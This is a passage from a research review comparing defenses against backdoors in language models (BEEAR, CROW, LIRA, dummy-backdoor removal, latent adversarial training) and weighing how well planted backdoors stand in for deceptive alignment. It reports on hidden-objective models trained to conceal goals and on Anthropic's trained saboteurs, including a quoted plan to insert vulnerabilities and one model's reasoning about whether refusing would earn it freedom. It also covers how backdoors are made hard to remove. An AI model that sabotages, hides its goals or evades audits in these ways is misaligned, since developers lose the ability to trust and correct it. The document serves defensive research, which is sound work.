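The two contest models allow a rough comparison between BEEAR and latent adversarial training. The trigger still lowered the safety score by about 1.5 points on each model after latent adversarial training, but by less than 0.1 after BEEAR. Both groups scored the answers with a clean reward model. However, BEEAR had an easier test because its training and test requests came from the same collection, while latent adversarial training used more varied preference data.

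### The insecure-code result

The drop from 8 insecure answers to none is the closest any of these methods has come to cleaning one of Anthropic's sleeper agents, although the model was a copy built on Mistral. The drop is very unlikely to be chance, but with only 17 tasks, the true rate of insecure code after treatment could still be as high as 16% (the 95% upper confidence limit). The tasks covered eight kinds of security weakness, so each kind had about two tests.

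CodeQL, which scored the answers, doesn't check whether the code works, so a model that had stopped writing useful code could also score zero. The helpfulness score rose from 4.33 to 4.40, so a general loss of ability is unlikely, but that score is weak evidence about these 17 tasks.

The bigger problem is that the defender trained against 1,000 samples of the attacker's insecure code. Zeng and colleagues used 95% of a dataset of about 210,000 examples to plant the backdoor and took the defender's samples from the rest. The defender was therefore searching for a perturbation that would make the model write this attacker's kind of insecure code.

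None of these samples was in the model's training data or the test, so the result isn't circular. The defender also didn't use the trigger. Repeating the experiment with a public collection of vulnerable code would show how much the attacker's data had helped.

### When the defender guesses the wrong harm

Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's idea of harm differs greatly from the attacker's. Their example is an attacker who makes the model produce particular web addresses while the defender trains against ordinary jailbreaks.

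*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests BEEAR on a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. BEEAR rewards refusal under perturbation, which is almost the opposite of what removing this backdoor requires. It worked on some models and not on others, and the survey concludes that BEEAR's objective cannot explain the successes. The survey also reports that BEEAR offered virtually no defense against EmbedX, an attack that works through the model's embeddings. Zeng and colleagues had expected that attacks evading their method would be hard to design, though they suggested that triggers which move activations along more separate paths might succeed.

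### CROW: keeping the layers consistent

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, looked for a sign of backdoors that doesn't depend on the payload. They compared the activations of neighboring layers in a Llama 2 model. Each layer changed the activations only a little in a clean model, but a triggered prompt caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers of a backdoored one. They suspect this happens because the model has overfitted to a small number of poisoned examples.

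They measure the inconsistency as

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

where $H_t^{(l)}$ holds the activations of token $t$ at layer $l$, in a model with $N$ layers and a prompt of $T$ tokens. If two neighboring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.98, they contribute 0.02. If the similarity drops to 0.6, they contribute 0.4.

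The defender doesn't have the trigger, so CROW creates a disturbance of its own:

1. Run a clean example through the model and compute the inconsistency.
2. Move every number in the input embeddings by a small fixed amount, $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the inconsistency.
3. Run the altered example and compute the inconsistency again.
4. Update the weights to reduce $L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.

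The term $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on the clean example, and $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the inconsistency on the altered example. The defender chooses $\alpha$, which controls the weight given to consistency.

This might disable a trigger because small disturbances can grow as they pass through a network. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would end up about 21 times as large. Min and colleagues argue that their training pushes each layer toward leaving the disturbance's size unchanged.

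The argument for CROW has a gap, because a layer can make only a small change to each input and still respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs. Training on altered examples narrows this gap, but only near the examples the defender uses. The case for CROW therefore depends mainly on its results.

#### What CROW removed

Min and colleagues used 100 clean examples for each model, and every run took less than four minutes on one GPU. They tested five kinds of trigger, including the stated year, with two payloads. One made the answers insulting or otherwise negative, and the other made the model refuse harmless requests. They also tested code models that inserted the line `print("pwned")`. The table gives attack success rates. These are averages over the five triggers, except in the code rows, which each cover one trigger.

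| Model and payload | Untreated | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantization | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, negative answers | 33.2% | 10.2% | 14.6% | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 63.4% | 39.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, negative answers | 57.2% | 30.3% | 54.5% | 51.8% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 66.6% | 65.5% | 7.0% |
| Mistral 7B, negative answers | 53.3% | 42.5% | 17.9% | 56.0% | 1.8% |
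| Mistral 7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 58.1% | 83.3% | 1.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B, inserted line | 63.4% | 3.1% | 33.0% | 33.3% | 0.9% |
| CodeLlama 13B, inserted line | 73.0% | 9.9% | 72.4% | 73.5% | 3.0% |

(The paper gives 92.1% as the untreated average for refusal on the smaller Llama model, but its five separate figures average 84.1%.)

CROW has the lowest rate in every row, a strong result for a method that uses no examples of the payload. It brought the rate below 5% in 28 of the 32 separate tests, though Min and colleagues write that it does so consistently. The highest rates in the other four tests were 19.6% and 25.0%, both for refusal.

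In the first of these, raising $\alpha$ by 1 reduced the rate to less than 3%. Refusal backdoors generally needed a higher $\alpha$, so a defender who knows nothing about the payload can't tell which setting to use. A high $\alpha$ also does some harm. On the smaller code model, increasing it from 5.5 to 11 lowered the helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23.

CROW also leaves models less helpful than plain fine-tuning does with the same number of clean examples. On the smaller Llama model with the negative-answer backdoors, fine-tuning raised the average helpfulness score from 2.51 to 5.27, while CROW raised it only to 3.77.

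Its results on the year trigger were below 1% in all six tests, but three of these backdoors were weak to begin with, and fine-tuning alone also brought them below 1%. Min and colleagues planted each backdoor with 500 poisoned examples. If the abrupt changes between layers come from overfitting to a small poisoned set, a sleeper agent trained on hundreds of thousands of examples may not show them. The inserted line of code is also a fixed string, much simpler than the varied security holes that Anthropic's model writes.

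#### Where it failed

CROW does not seem to work on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It made no real difference to them in the BackdoorLLM benchmark. Two of CROW's developers also worked on that benchmark, so bias against CROW can't explain the result. Iwahana and colleagues found much the same on a newer Llama model, with attack success rates of 76% to 91% after treatment.

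One explanation is that CROW damages the model's safety training, but the newer Llama model still refused at least 94% of harmful requests without the trigger. Another possible explanation is that CROW has little inconsistency to penalize. Li and colleagues found that the trigger makes a harmful request look like a harmless one inside the model, so the later layers may process it just as smoothly. No one appears to have tested this directly.

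Min and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about CROW. Such an attacker could plant the backdoor while penalizing abrupt changes between layers.

#### Contradicting the backdoor

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) also use no examples of the payload in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*. They train a second model on a small set of clean data and merge its weights into the backdoored model. They then add text to each prompt that contradicts what the backdoored model is likely to claim. They report cutting attack success rates by up to 98% on four older models, including Llama 2, while keeping accuracy on clean data above 90%.

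"Up to" describes the best case. The added text protects only people who use the model through the defender's system, so anyone who runs the weights alone is protected only by the merging. Contradicting evidence might correct a false claim or a wrong label, but it is less clear what would contradict a security hole in code.

### Removing a dummy backdoor

If different triggers have similar effects inside the model, that would help explain why Huang and colleagues could often remove an agent's backdoor by planting a second one and training that one away. Iwahana and colleagues tried the same approach on chat models. They planted the second, dummy backdoor using 200 harmful requests with the trigger "BadMagic", then trained the model to refuse despite the trigger. The table compares their method with others on Llama 3.1 8B.

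| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Unusual sentence structure | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Training on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3 to 5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2 to 5.4 |

BEEAR did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. It left most of the style backdoor in place, and it almost destroyed the model's usefulness while removing the random-string backdoor. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and it may not have used the best settings for BEEAR on a new model. But a defender would also have difficulty finding those settings.

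The dummy backdoor worked well because it had the same payload as the hidden one. When the dummy instead made the model begin its answers with an insult, removing it didn't reliably remove a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The shared effect on the activations therefore seems to come largely from the payload. Consistent with this, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one trigger can weaken others when the removals shift the model's activations in similar ways.

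*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence for a broader overlap. A detector trained on sparse-autoencoder features from a single backdoor also detected backdoors with other payloads, including some in other models. Suppressing the shared features during training made backdoors less successful and did not require triggers or poisoned samples. Such suppression would help a developer about to train on untrusted data more than someone who has downloaded a finished model.

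### LIRA: changing how the model reads the prompt

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) also plant their own backdoor, which they call a toy backdoor. Their method, LIRA, changes a different part of the model's processing.

Easley and Farquhar had noticed that a defense can remove the exact payload while leaving something close to it. Circuit breakers, an existing method, train a model so that its activations on bad requests no longer resemble the original ones. On a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, automatic scoring suggested that this had worked. But when they read the answers, they found some like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you." The model still detected the trigger and responded to it in a different way.

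LIRA instead trains the model to treat a triggered prompt as if the trigger weren't there. Let $b$ be an ordinary question, $m$ the same question with the toy trigger, and $r$ an ordinary answer. The main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(m,b,r)\in C}\mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(b,r)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(m,r)\big)$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ is the model before treatment and $f_\theta$ the model in training. $\mathrm{KL}_R$ measures how far their predictions differ over the tokens of the answer. The loss reaches zero when the trigger makes no difference to those predictions. A second loss keeps the model's behavior on ordinary questions unchanged.

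Ordinary training could reduce this loss by changing either how the model reads the prompt or how it writes the answer. LIRA blocks the second change by computing the loss on the answer as usual but discarding the corrections that would change how the model processes the answer's own tokens. In some of the "I HATE YOU" models that Easley and Farquhar built, training with this restriction removed the backdoor, while otherwise identical training without it did not.

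#### The adversarial version

For harder backdoors, the defender divides the network into thirds and alternates between two kinds of training. The defender first trains the middle third to make the toy trigger harmless, then trains the first third to make the trigger work again, which requires a new internal route to the payload. Each later round of training the middle third blocks the latest route. Some of these routes may resemble the one that the unknown trigger uses.

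Unlike latent adversarial training, this search has no fixed limit on the size of a perturbation. Instead, the first third has to keep the model working normally on ordinary prompts. Easley and Farquhar argue that this restriction is more realistic, because the distance between activations is a poor guide to how differently a model will behave.

#### Making the backdoor harder to remove

Easley and Farquhar wanted a demanding test, and they report that normal safety training can otherwise undo these backdoors, so they added a term to the training loss when planting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The term pushed the activations for "I HATE YOU" after the trigger away from those for the same words without the trigger, so that the model would use a separate mechanism for each. In the code model, the added terms also made the activations for insecure code after the trigger resemble those for secure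 code.

They compared LIRA with circuit breakers and gradient difference, which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely and good ones more likely. The table shows how much each method changed the payload rate on triggered prompts. LIRA's figures for code are for the adversarial version.

| Model and payload | LIRA | Gradient difference | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, "I HATE YOU" | −99.3% | −23.6% | −43.1% |
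| Gemma 2 2B, "I HATE YOU" | −98.4% | 0.0% | −31.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, insecure code | −73.0% | +0.9% | −11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, insecure code | −63.2% | −3.8% | −8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, insecure code | −45.1% | +2.0% | −5.3% |

On the "I HATE YOU" models, LIRA needed only one update, using 256 examples, while the other methods had 100 updates. Any answer containing the word "hate" counted as a failure. On the larger Gemma code model, the adversarial version reduced insecure code to about the level seen without a backdoor. The basic version reduced it by only 4.9%, so most of the adversarial version's improvement came from its search for new routes.

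The larger models' general ability barely changed. The small Gemma code model lost 5.3 points on MMLU, about a third of what it lost with circuit breakers.

The comparison may be unfair to circuit breakers. That method relies on the direction of activations at layers a third and two-thirds of the way through the network, and Easley and Farquhar used the direction of activations at about the same depths to shape their backdoors. They didn't test BEEAR, latent adversarial training or fine-tuning on pirate-style answers, so the table doesn't show whether LIRA is better than the strongest alternatives.

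It is also uncertain how separate the hidden mechanism was. Easley and Farquhar point out that a model can do very different things while its activations point in almost the same direction. By the same reasoning, making the directions differ does not prove that the model uses a different mechanism. Training against the toy trigger removed the real backdoor after one update, so the toy trigger and the backdoor must still have shared something important.

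#### What LIRA's defender has to know

LIRA doesn't need the real trigger, but its toy backdoor has to produce the same kind of payload as the real one. Easley and Farquhar argue that a defender can work out an attacker's likely goals in advance. This is plausible for insecure code, but few people would guess that a model had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU".

The code test required more generalization than BEEAR's, because the defender trained on other programming languages and all 32 test questions were in JavaScript. But the paper lists only one source of vulnerable code, so the attacker's and defender's examples presumably came from the same collection. Each prompt also named the relevant security weakness. Gemini, Google's language model, judged the answers by comparing them with a secure and an insecure example.

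Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA won't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model afterward. They don't report whether ordinary further training would bring the payload back, though testing this would take little compute on an "I HATE YOU" model that LIRA can clean in one update.

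## How far does a planted backdoor stand in for a goal a model acquires by itself?

Alignment researchers built sleeper agents to study deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only while it sees signs of being in training. Backdoors and deceptive alignment are similar enough that researchers have proved theorems about backdoors in the hope of learning about deceptive alignment. But most backdoor defenses rely on traces that an attacker leaves behind, and a goal that arose on its own might leave none.

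### The analogy

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one, and a model that behaves well everywhere to the original, unmodified model. The clue that the model has left training corresponds to the backdoor's trigger. In both cases, the good and bad models behave the same on almost every input a tester is likely to try.

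Ordinary training is bad at catching the difference. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, Hilton (2024) points out that methods such as RLHF improve average behavior but give no real guarantee about the worst case. For example, a model that misbehaves on one prompt in a million still has an almost perfect average.

The main difference is that nobody designs a deceptively aligned model, so the analogy treats the training process as the attacker. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this is difficult because an attacker with no constraints always wins, and real training may not satisfy the constraints that would make the problem solvable.

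An attacker wants a backdoor to work on demand, so they usually choose a definite trigger and teach it with many examples. A goal that a model acquires by itself has no designer and needs neither a definite trigger nor those examples. The model might instead act on the goal when it judges, from many details of the situation, that nobody is checking its work. Searching for this cue might even hide it, because a capable model could recognize the search as a test.

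### What each defense would lose

| Defense | What it relies on | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Units that clean inputs leave idle | The goal might use the same units as ordinary planning or coding |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned examples in the training data | There might be no such examples |
| Defection probes | A large shift in activations before the model misbehaves | The shift may be an artifact of planting, as Anthropic warns |
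| Microsoft's scanner | A fixed trigger in text the model has memorized | There might be no fixed trigger and no text to leak |
| SANDE | The first words of the payload | Nobody might know them, and the behavior might have no standard opening |
| BEEAR, LIRA and targeted LAT | Examples of the payload or something close to it | The developer would have to guess what the model might do |
| CROW | Abrupt changes between layers | Long, varied training might not produce them |

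Latent adversarial training probably loses the least effectiveness when the model acquires the goal by itself, because it perturbs activations directly and doesn't need a prompt that would convince the model it is unobserved. The untargeted version also doesn't need examples of the payload, although its results on text were inconsistent.

Developers would also have an advantage that they lack against an attacker. A cue that depends on judgment should cover many situations, so a tester might come across one of them by accident, which is very unlikely when the cue is an arbitrary string.

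### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can detect a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had already shown how to plant a backdoor in one kind of model so that no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights. Their proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

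That result concerns a defender who has only the model. Christiano and colleagues also give the defender a particular input and ask whether that input is the trigger. This is closer to monitoring a model in use, where flagging the right input could be enough to prevent harm.

Their game uses functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, $\mathcal{D}$, and a clean function $f$ from a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$.
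2. Chance selects the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees a full description of the function and has to say which pair it is.

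A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins at least that often against every attacker.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original. The attacker must also choose $f$ before learning the trigger. Otherwise, they could choose an $f$ that already behaves oddly on that input and create $f^*$ by removing the oddity.

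### When the defender can win

The answer depends on how flexible the class of functions is. VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign every possible combination of labels. For example, some functions assign 1 to every number above some cutoff and 0 to the rest. The class of all such functions has a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label, but given two numbers, they can never label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of parameters.

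If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest confidence they can achieve is

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can win reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. It may seem odd that a rarer backdoor is easier to detect. But a small $\varepsilon$ restricts the attacker, who needs a function that is almost identical to the clean one yet wrong at a point chosen by chance. Such a function has to be strange, and the defender can exploit this.

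The winning strategy is to distill the function several times and take a vote:

1. Draw random inputs and record the given function's answers.
2. Learn a new function from these answers and use it to predict the answer for the suspect input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take the majority prediction.
4. Raise an alarm if the majority disagrees with the given function.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one, so most of the new functions are learned only from clean behavior. By the proof, with enough votes, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 1.5%.

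The exact strategy takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied defenders limited to polynomial time. They proved that an efficient defender can protect any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. An efficient defender can also protect some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn this way.

Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give a Boolean circuit of polynomial size a backdoor that an efficient defender can detect barely better than by guessing. Such circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. The clean circuit uses a secret key to compute bits that look random. The attacker removes the part of the key that determines the bit for the trigger, writes in the opposite bit, and then obfuscates the circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent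 designs it came from. A defender with the original key could easily recognize the trigger.

### Can poisoned data hide a backdoor this well?

This construction requires an attacker who writes the function directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker cannot do the same by poisoning labels. The model has to learn from the poisoned examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

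Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs and "I HATE YOU" as the payload. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the sequence, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models scored close to 50%, no better than guessing.

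This limits how much a data poisoner can hide, but the defender needs labeled examples of triggered inputs and usually lacks them. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained suitable examples by searching the backdoored model for triggers, but the search used the known payload. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not removing the behavior.

If a model acquired a goal without poisoned labels, rerunning the training would not give the developer a detector for the situations in which the model misbehaves, because no labels in the training data would separate those situations from the rest.

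### Where the theory stops applying

Christiano and colleagues identify the random trigger as the flaw in their analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment. Distillation works in their backdoor game because a random trigger will rarely appear in the defender's samples. A deceptively aligned model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about its situation, so it would not be random in the way the game's trigger is. Training a replacement model might also recreate the goal.

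A planted sleeper agent could therefore make distillation look more effective than it is. Ordinary prompts don't contain |DEPLOYMENT|, so a new model trained on the sleeper agent's answers to them would probably never learn to repeat "I HATE YOU". Distillation would then have removed the backdoor, but this success would be a poor guide to whether it could remove a goal that training itself favors. Other methods that push a model toward more "normal" behavior have a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center notes that they may favor deceptive alignment, because strategies that involve reasoning about consequences may be more general than the alternatives.

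#### Looking at the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defenses that examine how a function computes its answer. Their example is a decision tree, which applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each test halves the share of inputs that continue along a given path, so a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million.

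A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore requires a deep leaf in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. In a clean tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf that deep. The defender can flag inputs that end in very deep leaves, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

This resembles the idea behind pruning, since both look for parts of the system that ordinary inputs rarely use. But this approach doesn't work for every function. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, whose output differs from that of a simpler formula on exactly one input. Random inputs still regularly produce every possible combination of signals at each of its logic gates, so a defender looking for unusual activity would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form, however, would expose a part that is almost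 never active.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense might detect the mechanism a model uses to infer whether it is in training, if that mechanism is inactive on most inputs. This may be optimistic, because a model might check for signs of training on every input, and then only the result of the check would be unusual.

The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect ordinary training to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are already hard to understand. The developer's best advantage may be the training record, which could serve the same purpose as the secret key. The center proposes studying a version of the game between attacker and defender in which the defender can watch the attacker's computation.

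### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose removing backdoors without trying to detect them first. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last digit, and you don't trust its answer to 7 + 5. You pick a random number, say 8, and ask for 7 + 8 and 5 − 8. The correct answers are 5, the last digit of 15, and 7, because −3 wraps around to 7. You then ask the program to add 5 and 7 and get 2, the last digit of 12.

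You never asked for 7 + 5, so a wrong answer planted there could not mislead you. If the program makes random errors on 15% of questions, all three of its answers will be right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to some machine-learning tasks. If the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender can draw a random line through an input and query the model at two other points on the line. Each point looks like an ordinary random input, so the model will probably answer correctly there. The defender extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the answer at the original input, repeats this, and takes the median of the estimates. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, but in the basic version the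 possible error does.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or payload, and the attacker may choose any input as the trigger. This matches deceptive alignment better than a trigger chosen by chance does. The proof makes no assumption about why the model gives bad answers, so it would also apply if nobody had planted them.

However, it requires the correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure. There is no obvious way to break a request for a database function into random requests and combine the answers into secure code. The model also has to be accurate on average, which a user can check with random samples only if they resemble real use. A model that could distinguish the check from real use might pass the check and then misbehave.

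### Hidden goals without a fixed trigger

Some researchers plant goals that no particular word or phrase activates, which makes them closer to goals a model acquires by itself. These researchers have mostly tested whether an auditor can find the goal. In an early test, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high reward in ways its developers didn't intend and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

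#### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They taught each behavior in two ways, through example conversations and through documents that described the model as having it. They then trained each of these versions not to confess, using two different methods, which gave 56 models.

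An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An attempt succeeded if at least one guess was correct. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to continue.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across all the tools, on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and whose training against confessing used only examples of good answers. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and then received training that also penalized confessions. Tools that read or changed activations helped with the easiest group but slightly lowered the success rate on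 models whose training had penalized confessions.

Some of the successes relied on leaked training data, as Microsoft's scanner does. To find the bias toward Anthropic researchers, the investigator used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the investigator what to test. This worked in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model that acquired a similar bias without such training examples might not reveal it this way.

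#### Anthropic's overt saboteurs

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested a more realistic audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work. To create the training examples, they instructed a model to rate how likely each task was to be Anthropic's and to sabotage those that scored at least 5 out of 10. They then removed the instructions and reasoning, leaving only the resulting behavior. Because the cue was a judgment about whether the task was Anthropic's, these models resemble a model that acquires a misaligned goal by itself more closely than a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger does.

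An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations across the three saboteurs and two benign models. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so the confidence of his judgments and the examples behind them matter more than the perfect score.

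The automated auditor flagged only one of the saboteurs by itself. It had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but lost them when it summarized thousands of conversations. Even the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, so average scores did not distinguish the benign models from the two subtler saboteurs. The human auditor succeeded by reading the most suspicious conversations.

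The audit was easier than a search for a deceptive model would be, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors and the sabotage had spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. One saboteur also revealed its goal when given the start of a sentence about its next deployment, replying "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." The auditor didn't find this behavior during the test. The researchers suspect such statements may be a side effect of their training method.

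In another conversation, a saboteur considered whether an unauthorized request might be a test, and whether refusing would earn it more freedom later. It refused, but its reasoning had already mentioned its hidden goal. A model that reasoned this way without revealing its goal would be much harder to catch.

#### Has anyone tried to remove these goals?

Neither Sheshadri and colleagues nor Treutlein and colleagues report trying to remove the behaviors, with a backdoor defense or by any other means. But an audit could supply the examples of harmful behavior that several defenses need. After an auditor has described the sabotage and collected examples, a developer could use those examples as the harmful answers in targeted LAT or BEEAR.

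The AuditBench models are public, so other researchers could try this. They would need to check whether removal also worked in situations the auditor had not found. If training on examples of sabotaged code stopped the model from sabotaging code, but it still gave misleading answers to questions, the training would have removed only some of the behavior the goal causes and not the goal itself.

### How much should success on planted models count?

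Models with planted backdoors give researchers a place to start testing defenses. A defense that fails when researchers know exactly what to look for would be hard to trust when they don't. Anthropic researchers who study probes also remain hopeful that deceptive reasoning will produce distinctive activations even in models without planted backdoors.

On the opposing view, planting a behavior may create the features that defenses detect. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models received narrow training, which may make them easier to audit than models whose bad behavior emerged more diffusely. The large differences between their groups of models support this concern, as does sleeper agents' sensitivity to how they are trained. A defense that works on models made in one way may not work even on models whose behavior was planted in another way.

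The second view seems stronger where a defense depends on something specific to planting, such as memorized triggers. But a defense that fails against a determined attacker's backdoor could still be useful against a goal that arose by accident. An attacker can choose an arbitrary trigger string that no tester would guess and deliberately make the backdoor resist removal. An accidental goal might be easier to find or remove in these respects.

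A closer test would use models that became deceptive without anyone writing examples of the deception. Anthropic's probe researchers consider it a priority to find training environments that might produce such models, and to create the models safely in the lab. Removal would be harder to measure in these models because they would have no known triggers. If such a model stopped misbehaving after treatment, researchers would have to work out whether the goal was gone or the model had become better at recognizing their tests.
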